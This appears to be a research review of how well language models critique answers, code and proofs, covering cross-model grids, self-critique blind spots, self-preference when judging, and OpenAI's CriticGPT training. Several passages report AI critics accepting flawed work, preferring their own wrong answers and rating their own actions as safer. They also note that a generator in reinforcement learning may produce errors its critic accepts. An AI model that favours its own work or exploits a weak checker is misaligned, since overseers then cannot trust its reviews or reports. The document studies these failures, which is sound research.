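The researchers made a closer comparison using 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests. Skill at proving had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with balanced F1, which is indistinguishable from zero with 11 entries, but 0.78 with the flaw detection rate. Better provers rejected more invalid proofs, but they also tended to reject more valid ones. GPT-5.5 at its very high setting rejected 63.7% of the invalid proofs but accepted only 53.3% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 47.2% and accepted 96.5%, which gave it a higher combined score.

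GPT-5.5 was also the stricter grader on the full set. It wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker prover, wrongly rejected only 17 but accepted 251 invalid proofs, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5. Some of that difference may arise because Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which Intern-S2-Preview-35B gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated checks. This makes the set especially hard for that model, much as CriticBench was especially hard for PaLM-2.

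Accepting flawed proofs was still the more common failure overall. On the full set, all 11 entries accepted valid proofs more often than they rejected invalid ones. Most of the flaws GPT-5.5 missed were unjustified steps, false claims or incomplete arguments. It rarely left its own proofs incomplete (two such failures out of 94) but accepted 25 proofs with structural errors of this kind, so a model that avoids a mistake in its own proofs can evidently still miss it in others.

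Scoring only verdicts also exaggerated the difference between strong and weak critics. Judged by verdict alone, GPT-5.5 at its very high setting rejected about 35 percentage points more of the invalid proofs than gpt-oss-120b did. When the reasons also had to be right, the gap shrank to 23 points. If the same thing happens within a model family, curves of verdict accuracy against size, like those of Luo and colleagues, will overstate how much critiques improve with size.

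## Experiments that pair every critic with every generator

In a full grid, every model answers the same questions, and every model then checks all the answers, including its own. Researchers can compare critics on one generator's answers to measure the critics' strength, and compare generators under one critic to measure how hard their errors are to detect. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can rank critics, but it can't show how much harder their job becomes as generators improve. Self-critique tests change the critic and the generator together, so they can't separate the two effects.

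A study with one generator can make only the first comparison. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had several reviewers check code from a single generator. If an outside reviewer did better than the generator did on its own code, the design could not show whether this was because the reviewer was independent or because it was more capable.

A grid can also isolate a model's bias towards its own answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models check one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. They then fitted a statistical model that, in outline, is:

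log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = critic's leniency + persuasiveness of the generator's errors + own-answer effect

The last term applies only when a critic checks its own answer. It was positive for all six models and multiplied the odds of acceptance by 2.3 to 8.5. A critic that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. Jin and colleagues needed the other generators' answers to distinguish this bias from general leniency.

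### Google's grid of PaLM-2 models

In 2023, Luo and colleagues had PaLM-2 models of five sizes judge answers from all five sizes, using the arithmetic, code and factual questions used in CriticBench. Larger critics were generally good at judging smaller models' answers. The researchers had expected this because small models tend to make more obvious errors.

Larger models judged their own arithmetic answers more accurately. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, models of every size judged their own answers at close to chance accuracy. They also all did poorly at judging their own code.

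Luo and colleagues suggested that wrong answers in arithmetic come mostly from slips in reasoning or calculation, which rechecking can catch, while wrong answers on TruthfulQA come mostly from false beliefs. A model that has learned a myth will apply the same myth when it checks its answer.

They did not test this explanation, but later results support it. When Jin and colleagues had models answer a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. Checking is unlikely to help much with errors this persistent. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that critics improved results more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving one.

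However, some of the arithmetic errors in the PaLM-2 grid were probably not random, because Luo and colleagues had picked the most common wrong answers. The grid also gives only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether critics missed flaws or rejected correct answers.

### Fifteen models in both roles

In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues published a much larger grid that measures the two kinds of mistake separately. Each of its 15 models served as both generator and critic. Fourteen are open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other is OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size is not public.

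The 4,444 questions came from 12 benchmarks. Of these questions, 2,347 were mathematics problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level, 1,196 tested college-level knowledge, and 901 tested reasoning in ordinary language. Every question had a known answer, which the critics did not see.

Each model answered each question 64 times, producing about 4.3 million answers in total. Zhou and colleagues defined a model's generation ability as its pass rate, the share of its answers that were correct. They defined a question's difficulty as the average pass rate of all 15 models on that question, so harder questions have lower scores.

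They then took eight of each model's 64 answers to each question, four right and four wrong where possible. Every critic wrote an analysis of each answer, followed by a verdict.

Weak models make errors on both easy and hard questions, while strong models make them mainly on hard ones, so a strong model's errors could be harder to detect only because the questions are harder. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues compared flaw detection rates only on questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once. They used one wrong answer per question from each generator and averaged the results over eight random draws.

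### Errors from stronger generators

The critics detected a much smaller share of the flaws in the work of stronger generators. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the critics showed a similar decline in all three subject areas. Their acceptance rates were mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators, so a typical critic accepted almost all of a strong generator's answers, whether they were right or wrong.

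One reason is that stronger models' wrong answers contain fewer obvious errors. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These surface errors became less common as generators improved.

One problem from the study shows the difference. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely their sum is to be even. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The sum is even if both pick 2 (1 of 36 cases) or both pick an odd prime (25 cases), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

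Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added in the ten cases with an odd sum and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction and gave the right answer. GPT-4o overlooked the case where both pick 2 and reached 25/36 by consistent steps. Qwen2.5-72B could solve the problem, but it accepted this answer and repeated GPT-4o's false claim that both numbers must be odd.

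The fall from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect, because faulty answer keys probably make up a larger share of a strong generator's apparent errors than of a weak one's. The critic and the stronger generator also both come from Alibaba. In Lu and colleagues' grid of 12 models, critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Similarity can't explain the whole decline, though, because critics from other companies also detected fewer of the stronger generators' errors.

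Other studies have found the same pattern. Among the frontier models of 2025 that wrote and checked proofs for *Hard2Verify*, the weakest model's errors were the easiest to detect. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers in every setting.

This matters when a critic provides the reward in reinforcement learning, because the generator improves during training while the critic may stay the same. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that tests on a fixed set of answers may therefore understate how often a generator in training produces errors that its critic accepts. Nobody has measured this directly.

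### When a better solver is a better critic

Question difficulty mainly affected whether critics recognized sound answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, critics in the Zhou study wrongly rejected 49% of sound answers to the hardest quarter of questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Flaw detection rates showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to critics often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. In one example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as the critic, calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

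Mistakes like this don't explain every wrong rejection. On hard problems, when GPT-4o rejected a sound answer, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution 39.1% of the time. Other wrong rejections may depend on a benchmark's rules. One question states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because the text never says that mammals can't be reptiles. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer in favor of "no", as many people would.

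If critics check answers by solving the problem, better solvers should be better critics. Across all questions they were, and the relationship was close to linear. The pattern changed when Zhou and colleagues grouped the questions by difficulty:

- On hard questions, with difficulty scores of 0.1 to 0.3, a critic's own ability made little difference. Balanced accuracy on mathematics levelled off at around 65%, and in the other two subjects it stayed flat throughout.
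- On medium questions, with scores of 0.4 to 0.5, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the critic's pass rate, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy questions, with scores of 0.8 to 0.9, the rise was steady until the critic's pass rate reached about 90%. Beyond that point, small gains in pass rate went with large gains in balanced accuracy.

A simple model helps to interpret these results. Suppose a critic solves each problem with probability p and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It then accepts a sound answer with probability p. An open-ended mathematics problem has so many possible wrong answers that two wrong answers will rarely match, so the critic rejects nearly every flawed one. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about (1 + p)/2. The table compares this prediction with approximate results that Zhou and colleagues give for mathematics:

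| Difficulty score | Critic | Critic's pass rate | Predicted balanced accuracy | Measured balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2–0.3 | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.4–0.5 | A weaker model | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| 0.4–0.5 | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 90% | 75% |

The prediction is close for the weaker critics but too high for Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues argue that the plateau on hard problems occurs because even the best models solve no more than about 60% of them. But this doesn't explain why increasing the pass rate from 40% to 60% brought no improvement. Strong critics may sometimes follow a plausible argument instead of solving the problem, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes. They may also reach the same wrong answers as strong generators, so the errors would look correct to them.

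The threshold on easy questions may come from how the study measures ability. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both have pass rates near 100%, but their balanced accuracy differs by about 10 points. Once a model solves nearly everything, its pass rate can't rise further, even if it is still getting better at spotting subtle errors. A steady improvement in critique would then look like a sudden jump.

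A critic that solves the question itself and compares answers can also do worse than random guessing. On hard reasoning questions, balanced accuracy fell below 50%. If a critic always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct answer. When the generator is also wrong, the two choose the same wrong option about half the time, so the critic detects only half of the flaws and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, the two would match only one time in nine, and balanced accuracy would be about 44%.

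Lu and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger critics were more accurate overall and wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. But the share of wrong answers they accepted did not fall consistently with size, and it often rose. A critic's overall accuracy can therefore improve mostly because it recognizes more correct answers.

### Using a critic to filter answers

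A developer can use a critic to discard answers it judges wrong and keep the rest. The benefit depends on how often the generator is right and on how well the critic detects its errors. If s is the share of the generator's answers that are sound, a the critic's acceptance rate and d its flaw detection rate, the share of accepted answers that are sound is:

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − d))

Suppose a weak generator gives sound answers 50% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of those and rejects 70% of the flawed ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises the share of sound answers to 75%. Now suppose a strong generator gives sound answers 80% of the time, and the critic accepts 97% of those but rejects only 20% of the flawed ones. Filtering then raises the share to 83%. The gap between the generators shrinks from 30 points to 8.

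Zhou and colleagues found this effect when GPT-4o filtered answers to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma2-27B's pass rate was 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B's before filtering and 2.5 points higher afterwards, so filtering closed 75.7% of the gap. This was an unusually favorable case. Across all the problems in each subject, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of models.

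A strong model can also write fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) as the critic than as the generator. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o had a pass rate of 95.2% as the generator and wrote 482 tokens per prompt on average. When it instead checked answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the pass rate was 95.4% and GPT-4o wrote only 193 tokens per prompt. However, Qwen3-4B had a pass rate of 93.8% without checking, so there was little room for improvement.

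Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as useful a filter as GPT-4o only on the easiest and hardest problems and on answers from strong generators. In these cases, even GPT-4o improved the pass rate by about 10 points at most. On the easiest problems, few answers needed filtering out, and on the hardest, neither critic could reliably tell which answers were wrong. A larger critic helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty and with generators that were not too strong.

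### Reasoning models and newer generators

Most of the critics in the Zhou study answered without long reasoning, so the researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their reasoning modes. Unlike the other critics, these two detected more flaws as the questions got easier. They still detected fewer flaws in stronger generators' answers, though the decline seems to have been less steep.

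Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on the mathematics problems with a larger critic, Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters). It recognized correct answers more often on easier problems and detected fewer errors from stronger generators. They also found this pattern when they told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging the answer, or to check the answer step by step.

The grid measures critics' verdicts, not their written critiques. A critic whose answer differs from the generator's can reject the generator's answer without finding the faulty step, so the results probably overstate how often the critics could explain a flaw, as verdict scores did in Kong and colleagues' tests on proofs. Every question also had a known answer. A critic can't check an essay or a proof just by comparing final answers, so its ability to solve problems may matter in a different way for those tasks.

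The models are also old by now. The newest came out in 2025, and the generators answered without long reasoning. For stronger models, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, provide a small grid with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard coding problems, and each then reviewed both sets of drafts without running them. The reviewer had to return a final program, either the original or a corrected version. The paper's counts give the following results:

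| Writer | Failing drafts | Fixed by Claude | Fixed by GPT-5.5 | Working drafts | Broken by Claude | Broken by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 26 | 21 | 83 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 106 | 3 | 13 |

Claude was the stronger writer on these problems, and its errors were harder to fix. Both reviewers repaired most of GPT-5.5's failing drafts but only three of Claude's ten. This matches the pattern in the Zhou grid, but ten drafts is a small sample, and the problems Claude failed were probably harder. The test also doesn't separate finding an error from fixing it.

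A reviewer also has more chances to do harm than good when the generator is strong. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it fixed 3 programs and broke 13.

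## Experiments on finding flaws in one's own work and in others' work

A model's own answers differ from other models' answers in two ways. They contain the kinds of mistake the model tends to make, so it may repeat a mistake while checking for it. The model can also identify them as its own from their place in the conversation or their writing style. Self-critique tests don't separate these differences. OpenAI found in 2022 that larger models criticized their own summaries better, and Google found in 2023 that PaLM-2 models of every size judged their own answers to trick questions with close to chance accuracy, but neither result shows which difference mattered.

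If a model misses an error only because the error is in its own reply, pasting the reply into a new conversation should help. If it misses the error because its knowledge is wrong, a new conversation won't help, and the answer needs a critic with better or different knowledge.

### The same error with a different author

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model whose reply begins by giving 1 + 1 as 3 may stop there without correcting it, but if the user gives the answer as 3, the same model points out that it is 2.

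The test has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school arithmetic solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems that contain real mistakes by language models. Tsui counted how often a model went on to reach the right final answer, and defined its blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

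A blind spot of zero means that the model corrects errors in its own reply as often as errors in the user's message, and 100% means that it corrects none of those in its own reply. The value is negative if it corrects errors in its own reply more often. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Its blind spot averaged 41.4% over the three sets, compared with an average of 64.5% across 14 open models that answered without long reasoning.

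Adding the word "Wait" after the error, before the model continued its reply, removed most of the difference. These are the shares of errors that the 14 models corrected on average:

| Place of the error | Trivial questions | School arithmetic | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

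The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not do so on their own. Tsui attributes this to their training, because the examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions rarely show a writer noticing a mistake and going back, whereas text written by reasoning models often does. However, every answer in the test is wrong, so the results don't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

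Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. For example, DeepSeek made a reasoning model by training Llama-3.3-70B on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The original Llama model had blind spots of 46%, 69% and 32% on the three sets, and the retrained model had 11%, −3% and −5%.

Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model sizes, and it does appear in models from 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. How large it is varies a great deal, though:

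| Model | Own trivial errors corrected | Own arithmetic errors corrected | Own harder errors corrected | Blind spot on harder errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.8% | 27.5% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.0% | 58.0% | 15.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 9.2% | 25.4% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 89% |
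| Qwen3-235B | 56.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 56% |

The larger Llama and Qwen2.5 models corrected more of the errors in their own replies, though Qwen2.5-72B barely improved on the harder ones. The Qwen3 models show no steady trend, and the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the one half its size. Llama 3.3 is a later release than Llama 3.1, so the gap between them may come partly from training. Size seems to matter less here than what each developer did after pretraining.

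The blind spot does not measure how often a self-critic misses flaws, because the models were not asked to check anything and, in the own-reply version, could end the reply without comment. A self-critique prompt normally comes in a new message with an instruction to look for errors, which is closer to Tsui's user-message version.

Most of the errors were also not the tested model's own. Tsui ran a smaller test in which three models of 7 billion or 8 billion parameters saw their own real errors in a user's message, and they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Llama-3.1-8B had corrected 65% of the inserted arithmetic errors when they came from the user, though those problems were probably easier. Presenting small models' real errors as the user's therefore helps in at least a few cases but leaves about nine in ten uncorrected.

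Tsui showed that who appears to have written an error can, by itself, affect whether a model corrects it. Tsui measured how Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity differed between the two versions, then subtracted that difference while the model processed arithmetic errors in its own reply. The share it corrected rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a similar bias in how models judge actions. They rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it than when it is attributed neutrally. This matters for coding agents that review their own changes.

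### Reviewing in a fresh session

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation sees the instructions and reasoning that led to it, which might make the work look more convincing. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether removing that history helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, counting a reported problem as correct if it matched a planted error.

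| Review condition | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session, text and original prompt | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but did not clearly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). It found slightly fewer planted errors than the single review did. Its small lead in F1 came from reporting fewer problems that matched no planted error, and some of those problems may have been real errors.

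The first version of the paper reported that fresh sessions beat every alternative. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and excluded that run because it might not be genuine model output. If the run had been included, the fresh session's lead over a single review would have been significant. Another problem is that the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English. Since Song tested only one model, the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of a fresh session depends on model size.

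### Strong models checking their own proofs

*Hard2Verify* tests self-critique on errors that strong models made naturally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent competition problems, and human experts, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, judged each of the 1,860 steps. The same three models then marked every step in their own and each other's solutions as right or wrong.

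GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to accept sound steps they had written themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own sound steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. Gemini and GPT-5 both detected a smaller share of the flaws in Gemini's solutions than in the other models' solutions. Gemini's errors were therefore hard for another model to find too, and its low detection rate on its own work may not reflect blindness to its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps no matter who had written them, and caught few errors in the stronger models' work.

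*Hard2Verify* also compares checking with solving. For nearly every problem, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, which the paper takes as a sign that checking is easier. This is a low bar. If s is the share of steps that are sound, a the acceptance rate and d the flaw detection rate, the difference between the two shares is:

(1 − s) × d − s × (1 − a)

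This measure is positive whenever the critic rejects more flawed steps than sound ones. Across the benchmark, 58% of steps are sound. A critic that accepted 95% of those and detected only 20% of the flaws would be right on 63.5% of steps. The measure would therefore be positive even though the critic missed four flaws in five.

Size was a poor predictor of skill among the open Qwen3 critics on this benchmark. On steps from all three generators, the critics with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had balanced accuracies of 65.3%, 65.5% and 64.0%. A 30-billion-parameter critic reached 70.7%, ahead of an 80-billion-parameter one (67.9%) and close to the largest, with 235 billion (72.6%). The weaker critics failed mainly by approving almost every step.

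### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Gemini's proofs suggest that a capable model's remaining errors may be harder to catch than most. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) develops this idea into an "error depth" hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but that these are deeper, such as misreading the problem, and harder for the model to correct. Under this hypothesis, weaker models more often make calculation mistakes, which they can fix on a second look.

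Li gave three models 500 of the more complex arithmetic problems from GSM8K and had each model check and correct its own wrong answers:

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong | Corrected in one try | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 5 (17%) | 6 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 45 (27%) | 114 (68%) |
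| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 43 (29%) | 90 (61%) |

The strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors in one try, but it made only 30 errors. Three more corrections would have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's share, and the confidence intervals of all three models overlap. Even if strength had nothing to do with self-correction, the strongest of three models would come last a third of the time.

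The gap after three rounds is too large to be chance, but it has other explanations. A model that fails a third of the problems will solve some of them just by trying again. A model that gets 94% right is left with the hardest problems, plus any whose answer key is wrong, which self-correction can't fix. The three models also come from different companies and differ in much more than strength.

The evidence about the types of error is weaker still. Li had each model classify its own errors, without checking the labels against human judgement. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. But the figures for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) must leave out some of its 30 errors, since 13 errors would be 43% and 14 would be 47%.

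The recognition rates don't support the hypothesis either, because they don't vary consistently with model strength. They are also hard to interpret because Li showed the models only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it recognized, presumably because it solved the problems again and sometimes got them right.

No other model checked the same errors, so Li's data can't show whether they were hard to detect only for the model that made them or for any critic. The grid by Zhou and colleagues is much stronger evidence that some errors are hard for any critic, since critics of many sizes detected fewer flaws in stronger generators' answers. Testing whether stronger models are also unusually bad at detecting their own errors would require comparing how well they detect their own and other models' errors on the same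 questions.

### Preferring one's own wrong answer

Studies of self-preference come closer to such a test. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters choose between their own answer and another model's, without telling them which was theirs. Each judge compared its answers with those of the same seven models on mathematics, general knowledge and code.

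Larger judges usually chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. When exactly one of the two mathematics answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B picked the right one 92.4% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the 3-billion-parameter version. But when the right answer was the opponent's, the larger model still chose its own 86.2% of the time, and the smaller one 57.5%. The Llama models showed little of this trend in mathematics, with 32.7% at 3 billion parameters and 34.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

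A judge model could prefer its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the error, whichever model wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and comparing how likely the judge was to choose each one over the same better answer. Across nine datasets and 16 models, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with the other model's wrong answer. Most of this apparent preference was therefore bad judgement on questions that the judge could not answer.

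The remaining preference tended to grow with model size. For the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the two studies found:

| Parameters | Chose own wrong answer over a right one (Chen and colleagues) | Probability of choosing own wrong answer (Roytburg and colleagues) | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.7% | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
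| 7 billion | 63.6% | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
| 14 billion | 68.4% | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| 32 billion | 76.0% | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
| 72 billion | 73.5% | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

The excess also rose with size for the Llama models on MMLU, from −12.6 points at 3 billion parameters to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. But in mathematics, no Llama model preferred its own wrong answers to other models' wrong answers. The effect therefore depends on subject and model family as well as size.

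Part of the excess could still come from content, because a large model's wrong answers may be more plausible than those of its replacements. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only models of similar ability, and separately using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer. The results were consistent but less precise.

The remaining effect may occur because models recognize their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more it preferred them. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's.

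Reasoning before the verdict may help, but the evidence conflicts. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics test, Qwen2.5-32B preferred its own wrong answer 71.0% of the time without reasoning and 56.2% with step-by-step reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in the Qwen models.

A larger model can be more likely to choose its own answer when that answer is wrong and still make fewer bad choices in total, because it has fewer wrong answers. In Roytburg and colleagues' mathematics test, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had 71 wrong answers and chose them with an average probability of 48.1%, or about 34 bad choices. The 72-billion-parameter model had 20 wrong answers and chose them with an average probability of 54.1%, or about 11 bad choices. But a user who already knows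 that a model's answer is wrong has less reason to expect the model to reject it if it is the larger one.

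## Training experiments that separate critique training from model size

To measure how much critique training can substitute for model size, researchers need critics of several sizes, each with and without the training. Few experiments have this design. The best known is OpenAI's June 2024 work on CriticGPT.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues took answers that were mostly Python code from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Contractors edited the code to add subtle bugs and described each bug as a code reviewer would. Each contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own bug descriptions.

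The team used several months of these ratings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly contractors will rate a critique. They then trained the critic with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring critiques more likely while limiting how much the critic changes at each step.

The planted bugs made contractors' ratings more reliable. Many ordinary answers have no serious flaw, and when one does, a contractor may not notice that every critique missed it. A contractor may also be unable to check an obscure complaint, or may prefer the better-written critique. When contractors already know about a bug, they can judge whether a critique mentions it, and they agreed with each other more on that question than on any other.

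One of the published examples is a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this security hole and suggested a safer check. It also criticized the function, less reasonably, for opening files only for reading.

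### The 30-times estimate

McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes in the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT, and compared them with ChatGPT models that they had only prompted to write critiques. At every size, contractors substantially preferred the trained critic. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, but critique training reduced misses much more than the available increases in size did. By extending ChatGPT's trend line, the team estimated that a prompted model would need about 30 times the pretraining compute to match CriticGPT's miss rate.

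An estimate like this depends heavily on the slope of the line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT's miss rate falls by 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and that CriticGPT's miss rate is 7.4 points lower. ChatGPT would then need 7.4/5 = 1.48 tenfold increases, or about 30 times the compute, to match CriticGPT. With a slope of 4 points it would need 71 times the compute, and with 6 points, 17 times. A line fitted to a few models can easily be wrong by that much, and nobody had trained a model large enough to check it.

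The comparison may also be biased in either direction. For much of the data, contractors used ChatGPT as the critic to screen out easy bugs. If the test bugs came from the same mixture, some were in the test because ChatGPT had missed them, which would inflate the estimated benefit of critique training. But the production version of ChatGPT had far more fine-tuning than CriticGPT, which would make the benefit look smaller.

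### Planted bugs and natural bugs

The 30-times figure applies only to planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on bugs that contractors had already found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. These bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to spot. For these bugs, CriticGPT's critiques could leave out more of the serious problems than prompted ChatGPT's did, unless CriticGPT used its search procedure, which produced longer critiques. Contractors preferred the critiques written with search to ChatGPT's 63% of the time.

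McAleese and colleagues gave two reasons for the weaker result. CriticGPT had become more cautious, making fewer false complaints but also missing more real problems, and it had received less training than ChatGPT. It had also learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A trend line for natural bugs could therefore give a number much smaller than 30, or no number at all if the trained critic had no lead to convert into compute.

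Two further experiments help to separate these causes. In the first, the team trained a version of ChatGPT on less data, with a training time and settings closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without search caught more of the natural bugs than this version and made fewer false complaints. Critique data therefore produced a better code critic than ordinary ChatGPT data did, at least for similar amounts of training.

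In the second experiment, the team trained critics only on ratings of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to an automated evaluation in which GPT-4 replaced the human raters. The team suspected that contractors disagreed too often about critiques of unmodified code for the reward model to learn from their ratings. If so, the planted bugs helped mainly by making ratings more consistent.

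Critique training also did not help on the hardest code. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one. Critiques from an early critic the size of GPT-4 made no significant difference. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so the team had sampled many solutions to find ones that passed, but the critic had only one attempt at each. They suspected that this difference in computation explained the result.

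Later work confirms that planted and natural flaws can give very different results, though planted ones are not always harder to find. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests 12 models on code that describes computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by language models but 9 of 504 planted ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of code reviewers, F1 was 0.847 with planted bugs but 0.066 on real ones alone. The planted bugs in both benchmarks were small changes, such as a swapped operator, whereas OpenAI's contractors deliberately made theirs hard to find.

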